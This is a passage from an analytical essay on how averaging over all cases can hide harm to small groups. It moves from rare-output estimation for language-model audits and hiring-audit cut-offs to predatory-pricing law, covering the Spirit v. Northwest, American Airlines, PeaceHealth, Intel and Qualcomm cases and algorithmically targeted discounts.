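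Other researchers have tried to estimate even smaller probabilities. *Low-probability estimation* means estimating how often a model's output would have some property, given a known distribution of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that the fraction of $n$ sampled outputs with the property is almost always zero when the true probability is far below $1/n$, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. The paper studies a simple version of the problem, the probability that a model will choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next.

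*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares ways to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One existing method searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero. Another splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns $n$ examples into $n^2$. This method assumes the two parts are independent, which they often are not, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

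Their own method breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold toward the target, and one in ten of those passes the next, nine steps reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the activations that fall short and generates new ones near those that passed. It was less biased than the recombination method and did better in two of three models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it erred toward overestimates.

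A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the cautious errors. But neither method is ready for auditing a chatbot, because the models had only one to four layers and the "behavior" was a single token. Both methods also need access to the model's internal activations, which outside auditors often lack.

### Legal cut-offs for small groups

Regulators who require comparisons between groups have to decide what to do with groups too small to measure well. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which covers automated hiring tools, requires audits to divide each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. Audits must do this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. After public comments, the department added an exemption for categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

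The department's worked example shows how omitting small groups can hide a disparity. Among 2,571 applicants sorted by sex and race, the tool selected 52.2% of white men, the highest rate, and seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%. The women's rate divided by the white men's is 0.789, the only ratio in the example below 0.8. An auditor could omit that ratio because the 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants, which is below the 2% threshold. An auditor could omit every other ratio for Native American or Alaska Native applicants too, because the men, and both sexes together, are also below 2%.

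The threshold of 0.8 comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) of the EEOC, the US agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The guidelines have a 2% cut-off too, but with a different denominator. Under the guidelines, larger employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year on each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or the relevant workforce.

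The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

There are sound statistical reasons not to read much into the ratio for 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. A 95% confidence interval for their selection rate runs from about 22% to 64%. Even if the tool gave each of them the same chance as a white man, their ratio would fall below four-fifths about one time in four. An employer that had to answer for every such ratio would often be explaining results that were due to chance.

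But a cut-off at 2% of the data is a poor way to screen out imprecise ratios, because precision depends mainly on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the total. The department's second worked example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the audit has to include their ratio, even though one man's score changes the group's rate by 25 percentage points. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though its ratio would be very precise.

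The cut-off also leaves in some ratios that are mostly noise. In the example with 2,571 applicants, it falls at 51 people. But if the most selected group has a selection rate of 52% and a smaller group's true rate is four-fifths of that, an auditor using a 5% significance test needs about 180 people in the smaller group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Gathering more data is a better response than leaving the group out, and both sets of rules allow for it. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's guidelines let agencies consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. An employer with too few selections is supposed to keep collecting data until it has enough. New York lets several employers combine their records, and permits test data when there are not enough real records for a statistically significant audit. But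 combining records brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because one employer's bad treatment of a group can disappear into the average for all of them.

### Good totals as a legal defense

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982, opinion available on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court considered whether an employer can use a good overall result to excuse a harmful step in its selection process. Connecticut required state employees to pass a written exam to be considered for permanent jobs as supervisors. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed. Their pass rate of 54% was about 68% of the white candidates' rate, well under four-fifths. Four Black employees who had failed sued, arguing that the exam excluded Black candidates disproportionately and was unrelated to the job.

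About a month before the trial, the state promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates. It argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion held that the law protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black employees did not answer the claims of those the exam had shut out. The state could still try to show that the exam measured skills the job required. Connecticut had pointed to the EEOC's guidelines, under which federal agencies usually do not examine the individual parts of a selection process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. The Court replied that this enforcement policy did not settle what the law required.

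The 22.9% promotion rate for Black candidates combines 26 who passed, of whom the state promoted 42%, with 22 who failed and had no chance of promotion. Among white candidates who passed, the state promoted about 17%. The average was misleading because the high promotion rate among Black candidates who passed offset the exclusion of those who failed, much as very safe responses offset unsafe ones under a limit on average harm.

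Justice Powell's dissent objected that the employees had used group statistics to prove their case, so the state should have been free to answer with its own. I find the majority more persuasive about who was harmed, since a colleague's promotion does nothing for someone who was excluded. But Powell was right that the proof still depended on a group. With 48 Black candidates, a gap in pass rates of about 25 percentage points would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. If there had been only five, each with the same 80% chance of passing as a white candidate, two or more would have failed about a quarter of the time. Two employees in a group that small who failed an unfair exam would have had the same right to compete, but their group's pass rate would have done almost nothing to help them prove the exam was unfair.

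## Predatory pricing and the choice of which sales to average

*Predatory pricing* means charging low prices that drive out a rival, then raising them once the rival has gone. In *The American Airlines Case*, Edlin and Farrell describe it as a deal that is good for consumers, usually in the short run, but harms them in the long run by eliminating competition. A firm accused of it can answer that it made money on its sales as a whole, so its prices cannot have been too low. This defense relies on a good total, as the state's did in *Connecticut v. Teal*.

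An airline that wants to drive out a rival can cut fares only for travelers who might choose the rival, and charge everyone else as before. This costs less than cutting every fare, and it confines any losses to a small part of the business, where they may not show up in an average over the whole route.

### Comparing price with cost

In *Kenneth G. Elzinga Remarks*, the economist Elzinga (2006) recalls that early predatory pricing cases turned on whether prices were falling and whether the defendant's documents mentioned squashing its rivals, rather than on costs. Falling prices and such language are both common in healthy competition.

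In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed a price-cost test under which a price should be unlawful if it is below short-run marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and lawful if it is above. A firm has an ordinary reason to make any sale that brings in more than it adds to costs. A sale that brings in less leaves the firm worse off than not selling, so the firm may be hoping for some other benefit, such as a rival's exit. Company accounts do not show marginal cost, so Areeda and Turner used average variable cost instead, which is the total of the costs that change with output divided by the number of units sold.

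Elzinga illustrates the Areeda-Turner test with a television set that sells for $95. Its average variable cost is $90, and its average total cost, which includes a share of fixed costs such as the factory, is $100. The maker has to pay for the factory whether or not it sells the set, and each sale contributes $5 toward that, so it is better off selling even though the price is $5 below average total cost. The set passes the test because its price is above its average variable cost.

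In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must prove that the defendant's price was below "an appropriate measure" of its costs and that the defendant had a realistic prospect of *recoupment*. Recoupment means earning back the losses later by charging more than a competitive price.

Liggett, a small cigarette manufacturer, accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to push Liggett into raising its own prices. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled and then overturned. The Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find 18 months of below-cost prices and an intent to harm competition, but it ruled for Brown & Williamson because it was implausible that the company would recoup its losses. With 11–12% of the cigarette market, the company would have had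 to generate about $9 of extra profit to recover each $1 it lost, since its competitors would have collected the other $8.

The Court did not say which measure of cost was appropriate, because both companies had accepted average variable cost. When a firm charges several prices for similar things, lower courts also have to decide which sales to include in the comparison.

### One discount, three verdicts

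The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit had to make that decision in *Spirit Airlines, Inc. v. Northwest Airlines, Inc.* Judges Haynes and Moore (2005) wrote separate opinions, and Moore explained the difficulty with a small example.

Flying a plane costs $1,000 however many people are on board, and each passenger adds $10. The $1,000 pays for things like the crew and fuel. It still counts as a variable cost because the airline could avoid it by dropping the route. Flying 20 passengers costs $1,200, or $60 each. If ten passengers pay $120 and the other ten pay $50, the route takes in $1,700 and makes a $500 profit, even though the $50 fare is below the average variable cost of $60.

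Moore used the example to ask whether a court should judge each fare or the whole route. A court that compared the $50 fare with the $60 average would condemn a sensible discount. The flight would have earned only $1,200 − $1,100 = $100 with just the ten full-fare passengers. The discounted passengers raised that to $500 by filling seats that would otherwise have been empty.

Now suppose the first plane has no room for them, so the airline adds a second flight, which costs $450 plus $10 per passenger. The route still takes in $1,700, but its costs rise to $1,650, so it earns only $50. The second flight takes in $500 and costs $550, so it loses $50.

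| Sales and costs that the test compares | Discounted passengers fill empty seats | Discounted passengers need an added flight |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 passengers, all variable costs | $1,700 − $1,200 = $500 gain | $1,700 − $1,650 = $50 gain |
| Ten discounted passengers, an equal share per head of all variable costs | $500 − $600 = $100 loss | $500 − $825 = $325 loss |
| Ten discounted passengers, only the costs they add | $500 − $100 = $400 gain | $500 − $550 = $50 loss |

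Both discounts pass the route-wide test in the top row and fail the equal-share test in the middle row. Only the incremental-cost test in the bottom row distinguishes the discount that pays for itself from the one that loses $50. That loss doesn't prove predation, since the airline may have misjudged demand or hoped to build up a new route.

A test can also be too narrow to find the loss. Once the second plane is going to fly, each passenger on it adds $10 in costs and pays $50. An auditor who checked the passengers one at a time would find ten profitable sales on a flight that loses money, because the $450 is counted only when the ten sales are tested together.

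The route-wide test is an aggregate audit in which each sale scores its price minus its cost. Profits on some customers offset losses on others, as in safety compensation. Let $s$ be the share of customers whom the rival might win, $p_c$ the price they pay, $p_o$ the price everyone else pays and $c$ the average variable cost. The firm passes if $sp_c + (1-s)p_o \ge c$, which means

$$p_c \ge c - \frac{1-s}{s}(p_o - c).$$

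If the firm's cost is $60 and it charges uncontested customers $120, it can charge contested customers as little as $45 and still pass when they make up 80% of the total. If they make up half, it can charge them nothing. A firm that had to charge everyone the same price would fail as soon as that price fell below $60.

### Spirit's two routes from Detroit

Spirit was a small airline that sold cheap, nonrefundable tickets to leisure travelers. It flew from Detroit, where Northwest carried 78% of passengers and controlled 64 gates. In December 1995 Spirit began one daily round trip to Philadelphia at $49, on an 87-seat plane. Northwest did not react at first. By June 1996 Spirit was filling 88.5% of its seats and was about to add a second flight. Northwest then cut its lowest fare to $49 on all its flights and added a 289-seat plane, which had three times Spirit's daily capacity on the route.

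Northwest responded faster on the route to Boston. Spirit started flying there on April 15, 1996, with fares from $69, and Northwest matched the $69 fare the same day. It also increased its daily round trips from 8.5 to 10.5, although it had planned to cut its summer capacity by 13.7%.

| | Detroit–Boston | Detroit–Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest's lowest unrestricted fare before the cut | $411 | $355 |
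| Northwest's lowest restricted fare before the cut | $189 | $125 |
| Northwest's lowest fare after matching Spirit | $69 | $49 |
| Share of Spirit's seats filled during the fare war, by month | 17–31% | 31–43% |
| Northwest's lowest unrestricted fare after Spirit left | $271, later $461 | $279, later $416 |

Spirit abandoned both routes in September 1996. In the majority opinion, Haynes describes an almost sevenfold price increase afterwards. That is accurate for unrestricted tickets to Boston, which rose from $69 to $461. Leisure travelers who accepted restrictions had paid as little as $189 before Spirit arrived, so their increase was probably smaller.

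Spirit sued in 2000. The trial judge, Gerald Rosen, ruled for Northwest in 2003 without a trial, because Northwest had operated profitably on both routes throughout the period. His calculation included business travelers and connecting passengers, although Spirit had competed mainly for leisure travelers and offered no connections.

Spirit's economist, Daniel Kaplan, used the same accounting system as Northwest's economist, Janusz Ordover, and reached the opposite conclusion. Kaplan calculated that the $69 fare to Boston brought in $61.98 after commissions and other adjustments, $10.75 less than the average variable cost per passenger. The $49 fare to Philadelphia fell short by $11.86. Kaplan then counted everyone who paid less than $225 as price-sensitive and found average losses of $8.07 per passenger to Boston and $6.53 to Philadelphia.

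Ordover counted all passengers and added the profit from connecting passengers' other flights. By this measure, Northwest made about $58 per passenger on the Boston route in June 1996, even after paying for the planes. The two economists also valued the planes differently, but they mainly disagreed about whose fares to count.

Kaplan's own figures suggest that the route as a whole could easily pass. About three-quarters of Northwest's Boston passengers paid $69 or less. If that share holds for everyone on the route, the other quarter had to pay only about $104 each, on average, for revenue to cover all the variable costs.

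The Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed Rosen's ruling in November 2005. The majority held that a reasonable jury could treat leisure travelers as a separate market and find that Northwest's prices in that market were below cost. Moore thought both sides' experts were credible and a jury should choose between them. The court did not find that Northwest had engaged in predatory pricing. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Spirit Airlines Inc v. NW Airlines Inc* (2009), shows that Northwest then petitioned the Supreme Court too late, and it lists no trial as of February 2009.

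The majority also suggested that Northwest could be liable even if its prices were above average variable cost, because it had combined deep discounts with a rapid expansion of capacity. This surprised even Elzinga, who had been an expert for Spirit. Burton (2007) argued in *Antitrust* that the court was wrong to overturn the summary judgment.

### Who chooses the group

Antitrust law already has a way to decide which sales to average. Courts define a "relevant market", roughly the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. The Sixth Circuit's majority held that if the evidence supports a separate market, a court should compare price with cost within that market rather than across everything the defendant sells.

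An earlier court had tested bar exam workshops separately from the full review course, and another had separated generic boat anchors from a well-known brand. But in 1987 the Sixth Circuit refused to test a free first directory listing on its own, because it was not a separate product from the paid listings.

Products sold at different prices can still belong to the same market because, as Elzinga points out, customers or sellers can often switch between a cheap version and an expensive one. He thought air travel was an exception because Northwest's fares had formed two distinct clusters before the fare war, and because Spirit could not simply move into the business market when Northwest went after its leisure customers. Evidence from Northwest gives him some support. Its documents describe fare restrictions as an attempt at segmentation, and its manager for domestic pricing testified that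 business and leisure were separate markets.

The Eighth Circuit had taken a different approach in April 1993, two months before *Brooke Group*. A tour operator accused Northwest and its subsidiary Mainline of selling airline seats below cost in the summer of 1988. A jury agreed and awarded $235,000, which the trial court tripled. In *International Travel Arrangers v. NWA, Inc*, Judge Friedman (1993) overturned the award because the tour operator's accountant had examined only some of the fares. Friedman held that the comparison with cost had to include all of Mainline's prices on the routes concerned.

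The accountant's study deserved this treatment because, on four of the seven routes, he had left out higher fares that exceeded average total cost. He admitted that his assignment was to present the fares that did not. Mainline had sold 68% of its Los Angeles seats at the higher price in July and 72% in August. An analyst who selects only sales priced below average cost will always find a price below average cost. He had also used average total cost, which is a harder standard for a fare to meet than average variable cost.

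But the rule Friedman drew from this goes further than the facts required. It would pass the added flight that loses $50, because the route as a whole still earns $50. A less drastic rule would let the plaintiff test a narrow group of sales as long as the group was defined by something other than its low prices, such as the arrival of a rival or an increase in capacity.

Kaplan's $225 cut-off comes close to violating even this rule, since he sorted passengers by what they paid. The cut-off did not guarantee that he would find a loss, because $225 is about three times the average variable cost on the Boston route. But some business travelers probably bought the $69 tickets too, and Kaplan's method would count them as price-sensitive. A group defined by travelers' behavior before the fare war would have been more convincing.

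### Costs that passengers share

Ordover's deeper objection was that Kaplan had divided shared costs equally among passengers. Most of an airline's variable costs are shared by everyone on a flight, and no fact determines how much of the pilot's salary belongs to each passenger. Ordover argued that an equal split was arbitrary and that passengers who paid more could just as reasonably bear more of the shared costs.

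In Moore's example, if the airline divides the $1,000 shared cost equally, each discounted passenger costs $60, including the $10 that each one adds, so the airline loses $10 on a $50 fare. If it divides the $1,000 in proportion to fares, each discounted passenger costs about $39, and the airline makes about $11. The discount loses money only if the airline assigns more than $400 of the shared cost to the ten discounted passengers.

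Economists can narrow the range of possible costs per passenger but can't settle on one figure. Adding the ten discounted passengers to a flight that is leaving anyway costs $10 each. A flight for those ten alone would cost $110 each. Any cost between $10 and $110 is therefore defensible, and the $50 fare falls well inside that range.

This is a strong argument against testing a narrow group by its equal share of all costs. Such a test would discourage airlines from selling seats that would otherwise fly empty, which would benefit no one. Harm from a chatbot is easier to assign to individual cases, since a judge can usually identify a harmful response without first dividing a total among all users. But shared costs cause the same difficulty in tests of bundled discounts and of algorithms that set individual prices.

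Ordover proposed his own incremental test rather than concluding that only route-wide averages make sense. The test adds the costs that the additional passengers impose directly to the shared costs of the additional capacity, then divides the total by the number of additional passengers. He reported that Northwest's low fares passed this test on both routes.

Elzinga had described much the same test on behalf of Spirit. He argued that cutting fares on existing flights would seldom drive out a rival, since those flights could not take many more passengers. He said the relevant comparison was between the revenue and the cost of the flights Northwest had added. But Kaplan calculated his published figures by dividing all the variable costs on a route by all its passengers, on the grounds that additional flights cost roughly as much per passenger as existing ones. If so, his average is a fair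 estimate of the cost of carrying people on added capacity but too high for those who filled empty seats.

The dispute therefore depended partly on how many of the discounted passengers needed the new capacity. On the Philadelphia route, Northwest averaged well over 30,000 passengers a month, and Spirit never carried more than 1,700. Taking all of Spirit's customers would have increased Northwest's traffic by less than 6%, which existing flights might have absorbed. However, low fares also create demand for seats from people who would not otherwise have traveled.

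Ordover also argued that even an incremental test can leave out a new flight's value to the rest of the airline's network, because the flight can bring in connecting passengers and make the schedule more convenient. An added flight that loses $50 on its own passengers is a good investment if it earns $60 elsewhere. Kaplan replied that Northwest had been planning to reduce capacity to Boston before Spirit arrived, which suggests that more connecting passengers were not worth the cost of carrying them. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because Northwest made the plan when it expected to sell far fewer cheap tickets.

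### The government's four tests

Courts had already decided a larger case on the basis of shared costs. In 1999 the US government accused American Airlines of predatory pricing on four routes from its hub at Dallas/Fort Worth. When low-cost airlines entered these routes, American matched their fares and added seats, overriding its planning models, which had indicated that the extra capacity would be unprofitable. After the low-cost airlines failed to establish themselves, American generally cut flights and raised fares again.

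Nobody disputed that American's revenue on each route as a whole exceeded its average variable cost. The government argued that this average hid losses on the added capacity, and its experts offered four tests to find them. The Tenth Circuit rejected all four in *United States of America v. AMR Corporation* (2003), an opinion by Judge Lucero.

| Test | What the government measured | Why the court rejected it |
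|---|---|---|
| One | Whether profit on the whole route fell after American added capacity | It treated a smaller profit as a loss |
| Two and Three | Whether American's internal measures of earnings became negative | They included nearly all of American's costs, even those of its flight academy |
| Four | Whether the added capacity brought in less revenue than it cost | It included shared costs that American's accounting system had divided arbitrarily |

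Lucero explained the fault in Test One with an example. A route takes in $20.6 million and costs $18 million. The airline adds a flight that costs $500,000 and takes in $1 million, but its other flights on the route lose $600,000 in revenue. The added flight earns a $500,000 profit by itself, yet profit on the route falls from $2.6 million to $2.5 million, so the flight would count as predatory under Test One.

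An economist could defend Test One here. The flight adds $400,000 to the airline's total revenue and $500,000 to its costs, so an airline that cared only about its profit on this route would not offer it. Lucero answered that such a rule would condemn nearly every expansion of output. When a dominant firm sells more, it usually takes some sales from itself, and customers still benefit from the expansion.

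Test Four had the right design. The court accepted that average variable cost alone could obscure some predatory schemes, and it did not object to comparing the revenue from added capacity with the cost of adding it. The flaw was in the government's figures, which included the cost of ticket agents, arrival agents, ramp workers and security staff. These costs do not rise in proportion to the number of flights, so American's accounting system had to allocate them to routes by formula. The government's expert recalculated the test without some other disputed costs but left these in.

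The government could have answered this criticism by leaving out every shared cost. If the added flights still lost money, no way of dividing up the ticket agents' wages could have made them profitable. If they became profitable, the government's case would have depended on an arbitrary division and deserved to fail. The same method works in the example with the added flight, which loses $50 even when none of the first plane's cost is charged to it.

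Because none of the four tests was reliable, the court used the average for each route, which the government had said would hide the losses. The Sixth Circuit later distinguished Spirit's case because Northwest's accounting system separated fixed from variable costs and Ordover himself had accepted it as a reasonable approximation. The two courts therefore disagreed less about whether a narrow test is legitimate than about how accurate its cost figures have to be. *The Role of Economics in Antitrust Litigation* partly blames the courts' difficulties in both cases on scholars, who had neglected the cost questions on which the cases depended.

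### Why courts tolerate a test that misses losses

Courts know that price-cost tests let some predators escape. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Brooke Group* because predators and good competitors both lower their prices. A firm that might be sued over a deep discount can protect itself by not offering one, and its customers then pay more. The Court considered harm from prices above cost "beyond the practical ability of a judicial tribunal to control" without deterring legitimate price cuts.

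American's route from Dallas to Wichita shows how much travelers can lose if a court wrongly forbids a discount. Average fares fell from $99–108 before the fare war to $58–61 during it, and the number of passengers roughly doubled, to more than 10,000 a month. After the low-cost airline left, fares returned to about their old level, so travelers were not clearly worse off than if no rival had ever come. But they may have lost the lower fares that lasting competition would have brought.

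Friedman conceded that the Eighth Circuit's standards might make predatory pricing "extremely difficult" to prove, but he thought this was because firms rarely attempt it. The Supreme Court had also said in 1986 that such attempts were rare, drawing on the economic research of the time. A shortage of successful lawsuits would not be good evidence that predation is rare, because a test that averages over all sales would miss targeted predation even if it were common. In 2003 Lucero cited newer research arguing that predation can be profitable, and wrote that his court no longer treated such claims with its former disbelief.

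The recoupment requirement helps prevent false findings of predation. If rivals can easily return when prices rise, a firm that sells below cost has given its customers a bargain. Elzinga thinks predation works only where a rival leaves quickly and returns slowly. Detroit fit because gates were scarce. Spirit had to spend $100,000 to add its Philadelphia flight, and its landing fees were 25% higher than those of airlines with long-term leases.

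Another of Spirit's economists, David Mills, estimated what the fare war had cost Northwest on the Philadelphia route. Under one set of assumptions, Northwest gave up about $241,000 a month while Spirit was there and gained between $571,000 and $757,000 a month afterwards. Northwest would then have recovered the cost of three months of low fares in less than six weeks, and the next significant competitor did not arrive for 19 months. Ordover disputed Mills's assumption about the fares Northwest would otherwise have charged, and denied that other airlines would have found it so hard to enter.

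Whether a court finds recoupment also depends on which sales it includes. In the American case, the government argued that losses on four routes would give the airline a reputation for fighting newcomers, which would discourage them from entering its other Dallas routes and let it keep fares high there. The Tenth Circuit did not have to decide whether this was likely. If the theory was right, a court would have needed to look at just the added flights to find the losses, but at the whole hub to find the gains.

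## Tests that look only at the contested sales

The airline cases depended on whether the court averaged over a whole route or only over the flights the larger airline had added. Courts and regulators have developed a more definite procedure for bundled discounts and loyalty rebates. They work out which sales a rival could realistically win, assign the whole discount to those sales, and compare the resulting price with cost.

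### Assigning the discount to one product

Suppose a firm sells product A for $100 and product B for $50. A costs $60 to make and B costs $35. Nobody else makes A, but a rival also makes B. The firm offers the two together for $130, a discount of $20.

The firm earns $35 on each $130 bundle, since A and B together cost $95 to make. But a customer who prefers the rival's B has to buy A alone for $100, which leaves $30 of the bundle's price. The rival therefore cannot charge more than $30 for B. If it has the same costs as the firm, it loses $5 on every sale. A more efficient rival that makes B for $32 would still lose $2 on each.

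| Test | Price compared with cost | Result | Largest discount that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bundle | $130 and $95 | $35 gain | $55 |
| Whole discount assigned to B | $30 and $35 | $5 loss | $15 |

In the whole-bundle test, the $40 profit on A can offset a loss on B, just as profit on full-fare passengers can offset a loss on discounted ones. The second test, *discount attribution*, prevents this by limiting the bundle discount to what the firm normally earns on B.

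The Ninth Circuit made discount attribution the rule in the western United States in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth* (2008). PeaceHealth and McKenzie-Willamette Hospital were the only providers of hospital care in Lane County, Oregon. Both offered common services, and PeaceHealth had about 75% of that market. Only PeaceHealth offered complex care, such as heart procedures and intensive care for newborns.

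The insurer Regence asked PeaceHealth for two quotes. PeaceHealth would charge 85% of its list prices if it remained the only preferred hospital, and 90% if Regence added McKenzie for common services. Regence did not add McKenzie.

The difference was only five percentage points, but it applied to everything Regence bought from PeaceHealth. Suppose the two hospitals had the same list prices and 10% of Regence's business would have moved to McKenzie. McKenzie could then have charged at most 40% of list price without leaving Regence worse off. If 20% had moved, the limit would have been 65%.

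A jury awarded McKenzie $5.4 million, which the trial court tripled. The trial judge had let jurors condemn a discount without considering PeaceHealth's costs, simply because a hospital with fewer services could not match it. The Ninth Circuit overturned the award because such a rule can protect an inefficient rival.

The court rejected PeaceHealth's proposal to test the bundle as a whole, because a bundle can exclude an equally efficient rival even when every product in it is priced above cost. It also declined to use the actual rival's costs, because a firm planning a discount knows its own costs but usually not its competitors'. The rule it adopted subtracts the full discount on the bundle from the price of the contested product, and the plaintiff must show that the result is below the defendant's average variable cost for that product.

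One objection is that bundling often saves money. If delivering B with A reduces B's cost from $35 to $28, a price of $30 covers that cost. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) allow for this by comparing the discounted price with the cost of including the product in the bundle. The Ninth Circuit conceded that its rule might catch more discounts than the alternatives, and that courts had little experience with bundles.

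### The contestable share

A loyalty rebate on a single product can have the same effect as a bundle if the customer has to buy part of what it needs from the dominant firm. European authorities check for this with the *as-efficient-competitor test*. They work out whether a hypothetical rival with the same costs as the dominant firm could match the offer without losing money.

For example, a chip maker has a list price of $100 per chip and costs of $60. It offers a computer maker that needs 100 chips a 10% rebate on all of them if it buys them all from the chip maker, which brings the total to $9,000. The *contestable share* is the part of its demand that the computer maker could and would move to a rival. If that share is 20 chips, the computer maker would still have to buy the other 80 at full price, for $8,000. To match the $9,000 total, the rival could charge at most $1,000 for its 20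 chips, or $50 each. A rival with the same costs would lose $10 per chip, even though the chip maker's average price of $90 is $30 above cost.

In general, if $L$ is the list price, $R$ is the rebate per chip and $s$ is the contestable share, the most a rival can charge is

$$L - \frac{R}{s}.$$

| Contestable share | Highest price a rival can charge | Equally efficient rival's profit per chip |
|---|---|---|
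| 10% | $0 | −$60 |
| 20% | $50 | −$10 |
| 25% | $60 | $0 |
| 40% | $75 | $15 |
| 100% | $90 | $30 |

In this example, a rival needs at least 25% of the customer's business to break even. The law firm A&O Shearman uses the term "required share" for the share that an equally efficient competitor must win to enter the market profitably. The rebate fails the test if the contestable share is smaller than the required share.

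This test's weakness is that the contestable share is an estimate of what a customer would have done. In the example, the rebate fails the test if the share is estimated at 20% and passes if it is estimated at 30%. The European Commission acknowledges that different estimates can reverse the result. When the data are too poor for a reliable test, it judges the rebate by other factors, such as the firm's market power and the length of the scheme.

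The Commission's case against Intel failed in court over its use of this test. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly for giving customers loyalty rebates. The General Court of the European Union cancelled the fine in 2022 because the Commission's analysis was incomplete and had not established that the rebates could harm competition (*The General Court annuls in part the Commission decision*). The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the Commission's appeal in 2024 and confirmed that the General Court must consider any argument that could invalidate the Commission's conclusions from the test, including challenges to the evidence (*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*).

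According to A&O Shearman, the final judgment still treats the test as the general way to assess whether a loyalty rebate can exclude an equally efficient competitor. But an authority that relies on a narrow comparison must be able to defend how it decided which sales to include.

### Low prices for selected customers

A dominant firm may also offer a rival's customers a lower price than it charges everyone else, without using a bundle or a rebate. The European Commission calls this "selective predation".

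On September 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted its first full guidelines on unlawful exclusion of rivals by dominant firms and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its page *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The new guidelines do not bind the courts. The law firm White & Case, in *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, describes them as a middle course between a stricter 2024 draft and the more economic approach of the 2009 guidance.

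The guidelines take their main price thresholds from *AKZO v Commission* (1991). ECS, a small British maker of flour additives, had started selling to plastics manufacturers that bought from AKZO, a much larger chemicals firm. AKZO threatened ECS and then offered low prices to its flour customers. The Court of Justice held that a dominant firm's price is abusive if it is below average variable cost. A price between average variable cost and average total cost is abusive only if part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The European Commission notes that it examined AKZO's pricing of flour additives separately, although these were only part of the market for organic peroxides.

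*Post Danmark I* (2012) shows that a selective price can be lawful. Denmark's postal operator offered low prices to large customers of a rival that delivered unaddressed mail, such as advertising leaflets. One of these prices was below average total cost but above average incremental cost. The Court of Justice held that neither this nor charging different customers different prices was enough by itself to make the price abusive. An equally efficient rival can generally compete with a price that covers incremental cost.

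In the Qualcomm case, the Commission applied the price-cost test to a very small part of a market. Qualcomm was dominant in chipsets that connect mobile devices to 3G networks. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of a dominant position* (2024), the Commission found that from 2009 to 2011 Qualcomm had sold some of these chipsets below cost to two key customers, Huawei and ZTE, to eliminate a British competitor, Icera.

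The Commission tested three chipsets separately for each customer. Clifford Chance (2024) reports that the Commission treated Qualcomm's payments toward customers' development costs as discounts, which lowered the effective price. It then compared that price with *long-run average incremental cost*, which includes the cost of developing the product. Including development matters because chips are expensive to design and cheap to produce, so a price can be well above average variable cost and still not cover the cost of design.

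Qualcomm objected that the chipsets made up just 0.7% of the market, according to Digital Watch's *Qualcomm fined €238.7 million in EU antitrust case*. The General Court upheld the decision in 2024 but reduced the fine slightly, from €242 million to €238.7 million. It held that the Commission did not have to show that the below-cost sales covered enough of the market to have anticompetitive effects.

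The European Commission says it could also have grouped the products or customers into a single test, and that the right scope depends on the circumstances, which gives it a lot of discretion. The Commission cites no case in which a European court found below-cost pricing predatory but accepted that it did not distort competition, so the choice of which sales to test can decide the outcome. In *Qualcomm*, the Commission at least chose the two customers for their strategic importance, not because their prices were low.

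European law is also stricter than American law in that it does not require proof of recoupment.

### When an algorithm chooses who gets the discount

An airline can separate business travelers from leisure travelers only roughly, but an algorithm with enough data might do much better. Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, argues that a firm can use such an algorithm to identify a rival's customers and sell below cost only to them, while its existing customers keep paying a profitable price. Courts have been skeptical of predation claims partly because a dominant firm, with its many sales, would lose much more than its rival. That reason no longer holds if the firm can limit its below-cost sales to the rival's customers.

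Suppose a firm spends $60 a month to serve each customer and has 950 loyal customers who each pay $80. Another 50 people will buy from a rival unless the firm charges them $50. If the firm leaves them to the rival, it makes a profit of $19,000 a month. If the rival closes, those 50 will also pay the firm $80 each, adding $1,000 a month to its profit.

| Who pays $50 | Average price | Monthly profit during predation | Monthly cost of predation | Time to recover each month's cost |
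|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 customers | $50.00 | −$10,000 | $29,000 | 29 months |
| 200 customers, including the 50 | $74.00 | $14,000 | $5,000 | 5 months |
| Only the 50 | $78.50 | $18,500 | $500 | Half a month |

With perfect targeting, predation costs about 1/58 as much as a general price cut. Even an algorithm that picks 200 people to reach the right 50 cuts the cost by more than four-fifths. In both cases the average price stays well above $60, so a test of all the firm's sales would miss the $10 loss on each of the 50 contested customers, which a test of only those customers would detect.

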